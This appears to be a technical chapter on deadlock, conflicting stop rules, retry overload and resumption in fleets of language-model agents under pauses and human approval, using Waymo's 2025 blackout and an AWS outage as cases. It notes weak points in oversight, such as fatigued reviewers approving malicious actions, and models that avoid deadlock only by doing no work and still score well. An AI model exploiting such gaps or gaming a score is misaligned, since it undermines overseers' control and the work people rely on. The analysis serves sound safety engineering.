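To set a fixed order, the designer numbers everything agents may wait for, and an agent may wait only for things numbered higher than anything it already holds. If the review is number 1 and the lock is number 2, the release agent has to get its review before it takes the lock. A cycle is then impossible, because the numbers would have to rise all the way round and end where they began. IBM's OS/360 operating system used this method when it started each step of a job, acquiring storage, devices and data sets in a set order. But as Coffman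 and colleagues note, programs could still create a circular wait with the system's locking commands once they were running. A pause can also create a circular wait among agents, even if the release agent follows the order, because the monitor can make it wait for the review while it holds the lock.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes software that prevents cycles in another way. An agent that asks another a question sleeps until it gets an answer. The question wakes the recipient and cancels any wait it was in. The recipient is then not waiting for anyone, so the asker's new wait cannot complete a cycle. This guarantee does not hold if the harness has paused the recipient, because a question cannot wake it.

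### The banker's algorithm

A deadlock can become inevitable before any task is waiting. Coffman and colleagues describe two tasks that need the same two resources but take them in opposite orders. Once each task has taken one, both may keep running for a while, but neither can finish. Deadlock avoidance means refusing any request that would lead to this state, even when the requested resource is free.

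The best-known method is the banker's algorithm. Dijkstra (1982), in *The mathematics behind the Banker's Algorithm*, imagines a banker who lends units from a fixed stock to processes that have each stated the most they will ever need. The banker grants a request only if the resulting position is safe. To check this, the banker looks for an order p₁, p₂, … in which all the processes could finish even if each asked for its maximum:

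claim(pᵢ) ≤ free + loan(p₁) + … + loan(pᵢ₋₁) for every i.

Here loan(p) is what a process holds now, and claim(p) is how much more it may still ask for.

Suppose the shop has four test servers, and the release agent and the stock agent may each need up to three.

| Position | Release agent holds | Stock agent holds | Free | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes. Either agent could take the two it may still need, finish and return all three |
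| The release agent gets another | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes. The release agent could take the last server, finish and return all three |
| The stock agent gets another too | 2 | 2 | 0 | No. Each may need one more, and none is free |

The banker grants the release agent's request but makes the stock agent wait, although a server is idle.

A system in an unsafe state can still avoid deadlock. NYU's *Operating Systems* (2003), a set of lecture notes, gives an example in which three processes hold 1, 5 and 12 units of a resource and may need 2, 6 and 7 more, with 4 units free. The first process can finish and return its unit, but the 5 units then free are too few to guarantee that either of the others can finish. All three may still finish if those two request less than their maximum.

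Dijkstra could prove that a single failed search shows a position is unsafe, so the banker does not have to try every order. When a search gets stuck, each remaining process may need more than the free units plus everything the finished processes would return. In any other order, whichever of these remaining processes came first would face at least the same shortage.

The algorithm assumes that a process that gets the resources it needs will finish and return them, and a pause breaks that assumption. Suppose the monitor pauses the release agent while it holds two servers. The stock agent may need two more, but only one is free, so it may have to wait until the release agent resumes. The shop would need six servers for either agent to be able to finish while the other is paused holding three. With six, it could meet both agents' maximum needs at once and would not need the algorithm. A solution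 that needs fewer servers is to make a paused agent give its servers back.

The banker's algorithm is rarely used in practice. A set of University of Virginia course notes says its writer knew of no use in modern software, and points out that some programs cannot easily compute their maximum resource needs in advance. Agents that plan as they go have the same problem.

### Detection and rollback

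Systems can also let deadlocks happen and then break them. According to the Virginia notes, when operating systems cannot rely on fixed rules, they often detect a deadlock, kill a process and restart it. Coffman and colleagues describe a way to choose which processes lose resources. It assigns a penalty to taking each resource away and searches for the set with the lowest total penalty that ends the deadlock.

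In the shop, killing and restarting the repair agent would not break the deadlock, because the new copy would need the same lock for the same review. The harness has to take the lock from the paused release agent. That agent's half-finished update may be the evidence the monitor was meant to preserve, so the harness should save a copy of the update before reversing anything.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, measured the overhead of deadlock detection and rollback among language-model agents. They paired each of ten tasks from office work and server maintenance with a second task designed to conflict with it, and ran every pair ten times with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. One method they tested was two-phase locking, a standard database technique in which each agent locks whatever it reads or writes and keeps the locks until it finishes. With this method, the agents deadlocked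 an average of 0.81 times per run, and running them together was only 1.04 times as fast as running them one after the other. Because the tasks were designed to conflict, the deadlock rate is a poor guide to how often agents would deadlock in ordinary work.

In one pair, an agent repairs three services that are running a faulty version, while another sets up a trial copy of one of those services. Both begin by reading the state of the whole system, which locks most of it. After about 16 seconds, each needs to change something that the other has read, so they deadlock. The detector undoes the second agent's work and restarts it, but the agent soon has to wait again for the first to finish. Running them together takes 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds one after the other. Language-model agents are prone to such deadlocks because they read widely before they act, and they can hold their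 locks for minutes while the model generates its next step.

Rollback was possible in these experiments because each change had a reverse action prepared in advance. Lyu and colleagues stress that live systems do not generally have such reverse actions, and that emails and payments cannot be reversed at all.

Their own method uses no locks. It ranks the agents before they start, and the outcome must match what they would have produced by working one at a time in that order. When an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has read, the software notifies the later one, which repairs only the affected part of its work. Notices go only to later-ranked agents, so no cycle can form. The method completed the same pair in 32.8 seconds, and across all ten pairs it was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other. In 5 of 100 runs, an agent misjudged whether a notice mattered.

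Under this method, the software holds back irreversible actions such as payments until every earlier-ranked agent has finished. Pausing the first-ranked agent would therefore hold up every other agent's payments. If that agent may resume only after one of those payments has gone through, the agents are deadlocked again.

### Robotaxis that block one another

Deadlock also occurs on roads. Coffman and colleagues illustrate it with traffic around a square, where a car at each corner blocks the cars behind it. Two cars cannot share a space, each car keeps its space until the next one is free, no one removes any of the cars, and the line of waiting cars forms a closed loop.

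During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, and some blocked others. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require freeing cars in a particular order or several at once. This may be difficult if the company's software and remote assistants treat each car as independent.

The images of the jam do not establish that any queue closed into a ring, which would be cleared differently from a line. In a line, the front car has to move before the rest can, and it may be waiting for a remote assistant. In a ring, removing any one car lets the one behind it move, and then the next. If a tow truck can reach the cars, it provides the preemption they lack. Remote assistants who answer requests in order of arrival could spend their time on cars that are still blocked by others. With a wait-for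 graph of the fleet, they could start with the cars whose release frees the most others.

### Language models as dining philosophers

Researchers have tested language models on Dijkstra's dining philosophers, the standard exercise on deadlock. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same time, nobody can pick up a second one.

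Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave each seat to a copy of the same model. At every step, a philosopher could grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release its forks or wait. A run lasted at most 30 steps, and each condition had 20 or 30 runs. With five philosophers acting simultaneously and unable to communicate, the share of runs that ended in deadlock was:

| Model | Deadlocked runs |
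|---|---|
| Random choice of actions | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |

Every model did worse than random choice, although the samples are small and GPT-5.2's result is not statistically distinguishable from random choice. Identical agents with identical instructions tend to make the same move at the same time, and random moves break that symmetry.

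The February study then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that did worst, and changed the conditions around it.

| Change | Deadlocked runs |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds | 0% |
| Five rounds | 5% |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| Instruction to vary the timing of grabs | 0% |
| Instruction that even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left | 0% |
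| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

One round of messages was too few because the philosophers announced their plans but could not adjust them to each other's. With three rounds they could, and they did what they had announced 76% of the time. The extra rounds required four to five times as many model calls. The instruction about even and odd seats added almost no computation and produced 0.73 meals per step, compared with 0.56 for three rounds of messages and 0.28 for varied timing. Showing the philosophers a record of past steps had no detectable effect.

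The result for group size probably does not apply to other systems. A deadlock at a round table requires every philosopher to hold one fork at the same moment, which is less likely with ten philosophers than with five. The deadlock over the shop's repository can occur with only two agents, so adding more would not make it rarer.

The benchmark also defines deadlock loosely. It counts a deadlock as soon as every fork is in use and nobody has two, although any philosopher could still break the deadlock by putting a fork down. It also counts runs that reach the time limit. When the philosophers acted one at a time, GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 60% of runs and Grok 4.1 in 25%. In Claude's deadlocked runs, the philosophers alternated between waiting and grabbing without effect, and none released a fork before time ran out. So for most of the models,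 restarting workers one at a time after a halt would be safer than restarting them all at once.

In June, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested newer models under different rules. The philosophers took turns in a random order for five rounds, and a run ended in deadlock if every philosopher held one fork and was waiting for the other. These are the results for five philosophers, with 30 runs per model. Throughput is meals per philosopher per round.

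| Model | Deadlocked runs | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 0.105 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 0.076 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 0.088 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.020 |
| Qwen3-14B after extra training on this task | 90% | 0.008 |

Mistral's philosophers rarely deadlocked but never ate. They still scored 0.83, close to Claude's 0.87, because the study's scoring rule rewarded the absence of deadlock whether or not anyone had eaten. A harness that refuses all work passes the nonblocking test for a similar reason. A version of Qwen trained with the same scoring rule did no better than the original, though this was a single training run. Even Claude's five philosophers ate only about 2.6 meals in total per run.

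The two studies used different rules, so their figures do not show whether models improved between them, and developers have since replaced most of the commercial models. A more recent experiment suggests that even some small models can agree on who should give way. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents using seven small models had to settle 8,511 conflicts, mostly over which of two agents should pursue a goal. With five of the models, agents agreed in the first round in more than 90% of cases, and with Gemma 4 12B they did so in 99%. But two Llama models did worse than a simple greedy method with no language model. The task also involved no locks, so it tested only the ability to break a tie.

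### Coordination that is free of deadlock by construction

Instead of relying on the agents' choices, a designer can fix the pattern of messages so that no deadlock among them is possible. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, do this with a standard notation from telecommunications. A message sequence chart has a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message:

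```
  RELEASE AGENT        REPAIR AGENT          OPERATOR
        |                    |                   |
        |------ update ----->|                   |
        |                    |                   |
        |                 [tests]                |
        |                    |                   |
        |                    |----- verdict ---->|
        |                    |                   |
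        |<------------- approval ----------------|
        |                    |                   |
```

The designer writes one program for the whole group. Software then derives each agent's program from it by keeping only the steps that involve that agent. A single line in the original program makes one agent send a message and another receive it, so no agent can wait for a message that no other agent is programmed to send.

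Suppose the release agent decides whether an update needs a review, and the operator must read any verdict before giving approval. An operator who doesn't know about the decision can't tell whether to wait for a verdict. Bollig and colleagues' language therefore gives every choice an owner, and the software sends the owner's decision to every participant it may affect.

A proof checked by the Lean proof assistant shows that any partial run of the derived programs can be extended to a complete one. This is the nonblocking condition with completed runs as the marked states. The proof does not depend on what the language models produce. A model can also write the program while the system is running. In a small test on arithmetic problems, GPT-4.1 wrote an acceptable program on its first attempt in all ten cases. All ten programs ran to completion, but only six gave the right answer.

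The guarantee covers only the messages. The proof does not model what happens inside model calls, tool calls or human decisions. It assumes that each of them always returns a result and that every loop ends. If the repair agent's test run never returns, the operator waits for a verdict and the release agent waits for the approval. Bollig and colleagues leave calls that never return, and the timeouts they would need, to future work. A pause in the middle of a call has the same effect. So does a lock that an agent requests inside a tool call, because the chart does not show the lock. The deadlock over the repository could therefore occur in a program that the method has certified.

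A different approach is to check a coordination plan after it is written. In *TraceFix* (2026), a language model writes the plan from a task description, and a model checker, a program that searches all possible orders of events, looks for deadlocks. The counterexamples it finds, which are orders of events that end in deadlock, guide the repair. The difficulty of coordination depends on how the agents interact as well as on how many there are. Five agents with twelve message channels can be harder to coordinate than seven that only share locks, because messages can interleave in so many ways.

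### Stop rules that conflict

The rules of a stop policy can also wait for each other. Suppose the shop adds an audit agent that investigates faulty releases, and two teams each write a rule:

- After a faulty release, the release agent stays paused until the audit agent has reported on the cause.
- After a faulty release, the audit agent has no access to the live system until the release agent has confirmed a rollback.

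Both rules are sensible. The pause prevents a second faulty release before anyone understands the first, and the restriction keeps an agent with broad access away from a system in an unknown state. But if the audit agent needs access to that system to write its report, the two rules together leave both agents stuck. In this example, the marked state is the one in which the audit agent has reported and the release agent has confirmed the rollback.

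| Rules in force | What can happen | Nonblocking? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pause | Report, then confirm | Yes |
| Only the restriction | Confirm, then report | Yes |
| Both | Nothing | No |

Supervisors are nonconflicting if the system is still nonblocking when all of them act together, so that an event can occur only if every supervisor concerned allows it. For two supervisors, let K₁ and K₂ be the complete sequences that each permits, and let pre(K) be the sequences in K together with all their beginnings. The supervisors are nonconflicting if

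pre(K₁ ∩ K₂) = pre(K₁) ∩ pre(K₂).

The right side contains every sequence of events that can happen while both supervisors are active, and the left side contains only those that can still lead to an ending both accept. In the shop, K₁ contains only "report, confirm" and K₂ only "confirm, report". They share no sequence, so the left side is empty. The right side contains the empty sequence, which represents the system stuck at its starting point.

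For simple rules of the form "no X until Y", a designer can find such conflicts by drawing an arrow from each X to its Y and looking for a cycle. Here one arrow runs from "confirm" to "report" and another runs back. The shop can break the cycle by letting the repair agent perform the rollback and confirm it, or by letting the audit agent work from saved logs. A timeout on either rule would also end the wait, but it would skip the check.

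More complicated rules need the full test on the combined system. Masopust (2017), in *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control*, sets out how hard this is when each component is a deterministic machine that is nonblocking by itself:

| Components | Difficulty of checking the combination |
|---|---|
| They share no events | No check needed, because they cannot block each other |
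| Their number has a fixed limit | Efficient, although each extra component multiplies the number of states |
| Any number, sharing exactly one event, such as the tick of a clock | NP-complete |
| Any number, sharing any events | PSPACE-complete |

A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. No known method efficiently solves every case of such a problem, or of an NP-complete one. *On a Distributed Computation of Supervisors in Modular Supervisory Control* (2016) points out that this describes only the worst case. Masopust cites a program that checked practical systems with 100 million states on ordinary computers. The shop's model has only about 2,000 states, so the shop can recheck all its stop rules together whenever someone adds one.

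Designers can also restrict how they write rules so that conflicts cannot arise. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) proves that separately computed supervisors are nonconflicting if the model has certain properties, one of which is that no event is subject to more than one rule. That property alone would not prevent the conflict in the shop, where the two conflicting rules restrict different events.

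### Supervisors that see only part of the system

The test for conflicts assumes that each supervisor receives every event its rules depend on. When rules run in different harnesses, each harness may miss some events and receive others late.

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example from code review. One agent tests a proposed change, another scans it for security problems, and a third merges it if both results are good. The tests pass and the merging agent receives the result. A later test fails, but the merging agent decides before the message about it arrives. It merges the change, correctly following its rule on the information it has. A central log that lists messages in the order they were sent would show the failure before the merge, so someone reading it afterwards might think the agent had broken the rule.

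Bollig's method lets a rule refer only to events whose effects have reached the deciding agent. It also requires the test result and the scan to be for the same version of the change. This makes the rule enforceable, but it does not make the missing message arrive sooner.

In control theory this is partial observation. A supervisor must make the same decision after any two histories that look the same to it. When several supervisors each observe and control different events, the desired behaviour must be coobservable. This means that whenever an event must be refused, at least one supervisor that can refuse it has observed enough to rule out every history in which the event would be allowed.

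Under partial observation, decentralised supervisors generally have no least restrictive solution. Suppose that only one of the release and refund agents may act during an incident, and that neither agent's harness can observe the other agent. The shop can permit only the release agent to act, or only the refund agent. Either policy is safe, but combining their permissions would let both agents act. *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2016) proposes a stricter condition that always has a largest solution, and gives an algorithm to compute it. The resulting supervisors may refuse more than they need to.

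Checking coobservability is PSPACE-complete, and some problems of decentralised supervision are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve them in every case. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) cites both results. The shop can avoid much of the difficulty by sending every stop and resume event through one harness, or by having its harnesses report these events to each other and wait for acknowledgement. The agents' recovery then depends on that one harness or on the connection between the harnesses, so both belong in the dependency graph.

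## Throttling, overload and restarts that never finish

A system with no deadlock and no conflicting rules may still fail to recover if the people or machines it depends on cannot keep up. Suppose the online shop has grown to several hundred agents, and each needs a human reviewer's approval for large refunds and deletions. After a halt, 120 of them resume and request approval at the same moment. The reviewers are available and all the keys work, but the queue will empty only if the reviewers answer requests faster than new ones arrive.

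### A queue that feeds itself

If six new requests arrive each minute and the reviewers handle ten, the backlog shrinks by four a minute, so a backlog of 120 clears in 30 minutes.

Harnesses often send a request again when no answer comes, in case the first message was lost. Suppose that each waiting request produces a repeat once every 20 minutes on average. The repeats join the queue, take as long to handle as the originals and can produce repeats of their own. With B requests waiting, B/20 repeats arrive each minute, so the backlog changes by

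6 + B/20 − 10 = B/20 − 4 requests per minute.

The backlog stays constant when B is 80, shrinks when B is smaller and grows when B is larger. The backlog of 120 grows by two requests a minute at first, then faster as it gets longer. After an hour it is about 880, and 44 of every 50 requests that reach the reviewers are repeats.

The general formula for the threshold is

(requests handled per minute − new requests per minute) × minutes between repeats.

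Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, use the same expression as a cut-off in their model of an overloaded server. A throttle on repeats makes the interval longer and so raises the threshold:

| Each waiting request repeats | Threshold | What happens to a backlog of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Every 20 minutes | 80 | Grows to about 880 in an hour |
| Every 30 minutes | 120 | Stays at 120 |
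| Every 40 minutes | 160 | Clears in 55 minutes |
| Every 60 minutes | 240 | Clears in 42 minutes |
| Never | None | Clears in 30 minutes |

The throttle has to come early, because without one the backlog passes 160 after about 14 minutes, and from then on a 40-minute interval is too short. A halt can also cause the problem by locking reviewers out of the approval page. If the lockout lasts just over ten minutes, a queue that starts empty grows past 80 and keeps growing after they return.

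This queue passes the nonblocking test because, from any backlog, a long enough run of answers with no new or repeated requests in between would empty it. But such a run isn't certain to happen, and the larger the backlog, the less likely it is.

Whether the test detects the problem depends on how the designer models repeats. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) treats them as automatic. A server answers three requests per round and receives up to three repeats when more than four requests are waiting. It clears a burst of eight requests, but after a burst of ten, three repeats replace the three requests it answers in every round, even if no new requests arrive. No sequence of events empties that queue, so the system would fail the test.

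### Livelock and metastable failure

If the marked state is an empty queue with every agent back at work, the shop is in livelock, because its reviewers never stop working but the queue never empties. Engineers of large cloud services call this kind of breakdown a metastable failure, a term Bronson and colleagues introduced in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A trigger, such as a burst of requests, overloads the system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone, whereas an ordinary overload ends when the load returns to normal. Brooker (2021) thinks the paper overstates its novelty, because control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well.

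Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries kept more than half of them going. In over 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by throttling or dropping requests. The reports often left out details, so the researchers relied partly on judgement to decide which failures were metastable.

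Huang and colleagues also show that a metastable failure cannot happen if the normal load is lower than the system's capacity divided by the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the work. If each request may be repeated at most twice, the work can triple, so reviewers who handle ten requests a minute are safe only if fewer than about 3.3 new ones arrive each minute. The shop gets six a minute, so it is vulnerable, although it works well until something overloads it. To be safe with two repeats, it would need enough reviewers to handle more than 18 requests a minute. Operators often accept the risk because so much spare capacity is expensive.

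Retries multiply further when one service calls another. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that when half of all attempts fail, three layers that each retry up to three times can turn one request into an average of up to 6.6. Each layer makes up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 attempts, and 1.875³ ≈ 6.6. An agent that calls a tool, which calls a service, which calls a database, has three such layers. In the paper's simulation of correlated failures, 41.5% of requests succeeded with standard retries and 55.4% succeeded without retries.

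Researchers have since tried to predict these failures. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) models a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. After a 200-second burst at about twice the normal rate, the queue was still full ten minutes later. Throttling arrivals to 8 a second let the server recover quickly. Without retries, the same server has no metastable state, because its queue drains whenever requests arrive more slowly than the server can handle them.

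A cycle in the wait-for graph is a simple test for deadlock, and Farahbakhsh and Haeberlen's group looked for an equally exact test for metastability. They proved that a feedback cycle is necessary but not sufficient, since an ordinary queue has one too. In the 2026 paper, Farahbakhsh and colleagues add that the outcome often depends on the order in which the server handles requests. If it handles new requests before repeats, the failure disappears. The failure also disappears if clients use exponential backoff, waiting longer after each attempt, but then some requests take longer. An easier remedy for the shop's approvals is to have the harness attach each repeat to the request already in the queue, so that the reviewers see each task only once.

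### The San Francisco blackout

Some Waymo cars blocked others during the power cut of 20 December 2025, which affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests piled up, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited.

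Waymo (2026) gave the times in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Signals began to fail at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual number and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM and had its cars park or return to their depots in waves. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had causes other than waiting for confirmation, such as ordinary congestion.

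Because of the delays, Waymo vehicles held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City staff called it 31 times, and one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February. That is enough when few cars need help at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalled cars looked to him like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The blackout also took down mobile networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), so some cars may have had no contact with the assistants.

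This may not have been a metastable failure. The signals stayed dark, so the cause of the extra requests was still present while the cars were stalled. A feedback loop is plausible, since stalled cars slow traffic and keep other cars among the dark signals for longer, but Waymo's accounts describe only a backlog.

Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner. Staff can now also mark a region as blacked out, and a Waymo director told the hearing that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, ABC7 San Francisco reported. The company also described a system for deciding which operational problems to handle first. It would not tell the supervisors when it would increase its capacity to respond, according to SFCTA.

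Marking a blackout reduces the number of questions, which is faster than hiring people to answer them. But it removes a precaution under unusual conditions, and it covers only one reason a car might need help. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November 2026 after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

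### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had an outage in its Northern Virginia region in which repairing the original fault took less time than the rest of the recovery. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that at 11:48 PM on 19 October, a software error deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 AM, but customers could not start new virtual servers normally for most of 20 October. Servers that were already running continued to work.

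The reason was a program that manages the physical machines. It holds a lease on each one and renews it every few minutes with a check that needs DynamoDB. During the outage the checks failed, and over two and a half hours leases across the fleet expired. When the database came back, the manager tried to set up new leases for all those machines. There were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Leases that expire help against deadlock, but a long outage can make them all expire together.

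AWS had no procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers throttled incoming work at 4:14 AM and began restarting selected manager hosts, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 AM every machine had a lease again.

The delayed work then overloaded the system that sends network settings to new servers, and that system did not return to normal until 10:36 AM. Meanwhile, automatic health checks were testing servers whose settings had not arrived yet. The results alternated between failing and healthy, so the software kept removing working equipment from service and putting it back, and the extra load slowed the checks. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 AM and began to relax the throttles at 11:23 AM. By 1:50 PM, more than eleven hours after the database was repaired, new servers were starting normally.

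AWS is adding tests of the manager's recovery process, a throttle based on queue length, and a limit on how much equipment a failed health check can remove. The recovery tests matter most for a stop policy. A test with a few expired leases would have passed, because the manager failed only when it had to renew many of them. An agent fleet could overload its key store in the same way if all its keys expired during a long pause.

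### Bringing a fleet back

A circuit breaker is software that stops sending requests to a failing service, much as its electrical namesake cuts a current. *HiveMind* (2026), which describes a scheduler for language-model agents running at the same time, uses these settings:

```
          half of the last
          20 requests fail             10 seconds pass
  CLOSED -----------------> OPEN -----------------------> HALF-OPEN
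    ^                        ^                              |   |
    |                        +-------- trial fails ---------+   |
    +----------------------- trial succeeds --------------------+
```

The scheduler lets requests through while the circuit breaker is closed and refuses them immediately while it is open. When the breaker is half-open, the scheduler lets one trial request through and uses the result to decide what to do next. In the simulation in *Retry Amplification*, a circuit breaker kept the load to about 1.01 times normal and brought the success rate to within one percentage point of the rate without retries.

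A service that answers one trial request may still fail when a hundred agents send requests. For agents, the trial should be a harmless request, such as reading a record, because a trial payment would transfer real money. HiveMind's open breaker refuses all requests, which would include those from a repair agent using the same connection.

Agents should also not return all at once. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tested what happens when a model provider fails and software moves its requests to another. A hundred requests reached the second provider together, though its limit could be as low as 15 a minute. The rejected requests were all retried after exactly two seconds, which kept the provider over its limit indefinitely. Adding a random delay to each wait solved this, but many developers leave it out. *Retry Amplification* found retry code in 23 of 200 popular Python projects, and only one of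 the 23 randomised its delays.

Restarting in waves helps for the same reason. If the shop resumes its 120 agents together and each asks for approval, the backlog starts above 80 and grows. Two waves of 60 clear in 28 minutes each, or 56 in all. Three waves of 40 are faster, at 14 minutes each or 42 in all, because fewer requests wait long enough to be repeated. Each wave should start when the queue is short, not at a fixed time, in case the reviewers are slower than expected.

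A system can need a load well below its normal one to recover. Charapko (2024) describes a hypothetical service with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and a normal load of 750. After a metastable failure, it recovers only if the load falls below 500. Operators who restore the normal load too early may cause the failure again.

A stop policy therefore needs separate thresholds for stopping and resuming. The shop could stop giving its agents new tasks when 60 requests are waiting, safely below 80, and start again when the number falls to 20. With no new requests, the drop from 60 to 20 takes about five minutes. A single threshold at 60 would switch the agents on and off every few seconds, much as AWS's health checks repeatedly removed and restored the same equipment.

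Finally, recovery needs some capacity of its own. San Francisco's emergency staff waited on hold because the surge that stalled the cars had also slowed the hotline for reporting them. The shop could reserve two of its ten reviews a minute for the repair agent and for operators. Ordinary requests would then get only eight, even when the reserved two went unused, and the threshold would fall from 80 to (8 − 6) × 20 = 40. Putting recovery requests at the front of the queue is better because ordinary work can use whatever time is left. The shop then has to control who may mark a request as recovery, or every agent will soon mark its requests that way.

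### Approval as a queue

The figure of ten reviews a minute assumes that reviewers work at a constant speed and with constant care. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) disputes this by comparing two safety gates, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. By the 300th harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", and so may let through a malicious action that the first would have caught. Sending more actions to a person can thus make a system less safe. Reviewers in the study also agreed only moderately about which of 125 actions were risky.

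Each extra minute spent checking one item also delays everything behind it in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that checks AI drafts and finds that, because of this delay, the best amount of checking falls as the queue gets longer. That may be reasonable for routine drafts, but after a safety halt the queue is longest when the agents most need checking.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When requests exceed that limit, the system must slow the agents down, pause those with low priority or add reviewers. Automated rules can decide on low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. The company should also add known errors to the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch, because a team that approves everything will appear to have no backlog.

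A limit on the queue does not remove the excess work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a review system that admits submissions up to its capacity and sends the rest through a more demanding route with an identity check. If that route gets more people than the check can handle, a second queue forms there. The shop would have the same problem if it sent its overflow to a manager who can approve only three requests an hour.

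### When to throttle and when to pause

A throttle is often safer than a pause when work keeps arriving from outside. If customers send six complaints a minute, a one-hour pause leaves 360 waiting, while agents working at half speed leave 180. The throttled agents also keep renewing their keys and leases, so fewer need replacing when full work resumes. A throttle is often safer, too, when standing still is dangerous. Smith distinguishes between a car that keeps moving safely while it waits for remote help and one that simply pauses, which blocks everyone else if it is in an intersection. During the blackout, Waymo used a form of draining by letting passengers finish their trips for safety reasons, though this also kept cars on the streets for longer.

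If each action is harmful in itself, a throttle only prolongs the harm. A refund agent that pays the wrong customer once a minute makes 60 wrong payments an hour, and an agent that leaks a password can do so in a single action. In such cases the harness should pause the agent, or at least block the harmful action completely.

A throttle can also be too weak to end an overload. If the shop reduces new requests from six a minute to five, the threshold rises to 100, and a backlog of 120 still grows, but more slowly. At four a minute, the backlog stays at 120 indefinitely. At two, it falls below 80 in about 14 minutes, and the shop can then return to six. The deeper cut delays more work at first, but the shop can lift it sooner. Operators can tell within a few minutes whether a throttle is strong enough by checking whether the backlog is shrinking.

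## What must be saved to resume interrupted work

Once the queue has drained and the agents are running again, each agent still has to finish what it was doing when it stopped. It may hold an expired approval, or have sent a payment whose outcome nobody knows. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on large groups of interacting agents, argues that ways of interrupting agents need "safe resumption procedures" for when an interruption proves unwarranted. It also calls for overseers to track any work that a stopped agent has delegated to others. The paper does not describe the resumption procedures. A company also needs them after justified halts, because it will usually want to put the repaired agent back to work.

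### The contents of a paused state

Because a paused agent's keys expire and its information goes out of date, it has to check its saved state before it acts.

| Part of the state | What can change during a pause | What to check before the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Context and memory: the conversation, documents and notes the model works from | Prices, stock levels and other facts | Read again every fact the next action depends on |
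| Plan | Someone else may have done the next step, or the customer may have cancelled | Compare the remaining steps with the task as it now stands |
| Locks | A lease may have run out, and another agent may have changed the files | Take the lock again and compare versions |
| Credentials | Keys expire, and an administrator may have withdrawn a permission | Obtain new keys under the current permissions |
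| Approvals | The approver may have had second thoughts, or the agent may already have used the approval | Ask the system that issued the approval whether it is valid and unused |
| Messages in transit | The sender may have acted without waiting for an answer | Deliver each message once, and drop those that no longer apply |
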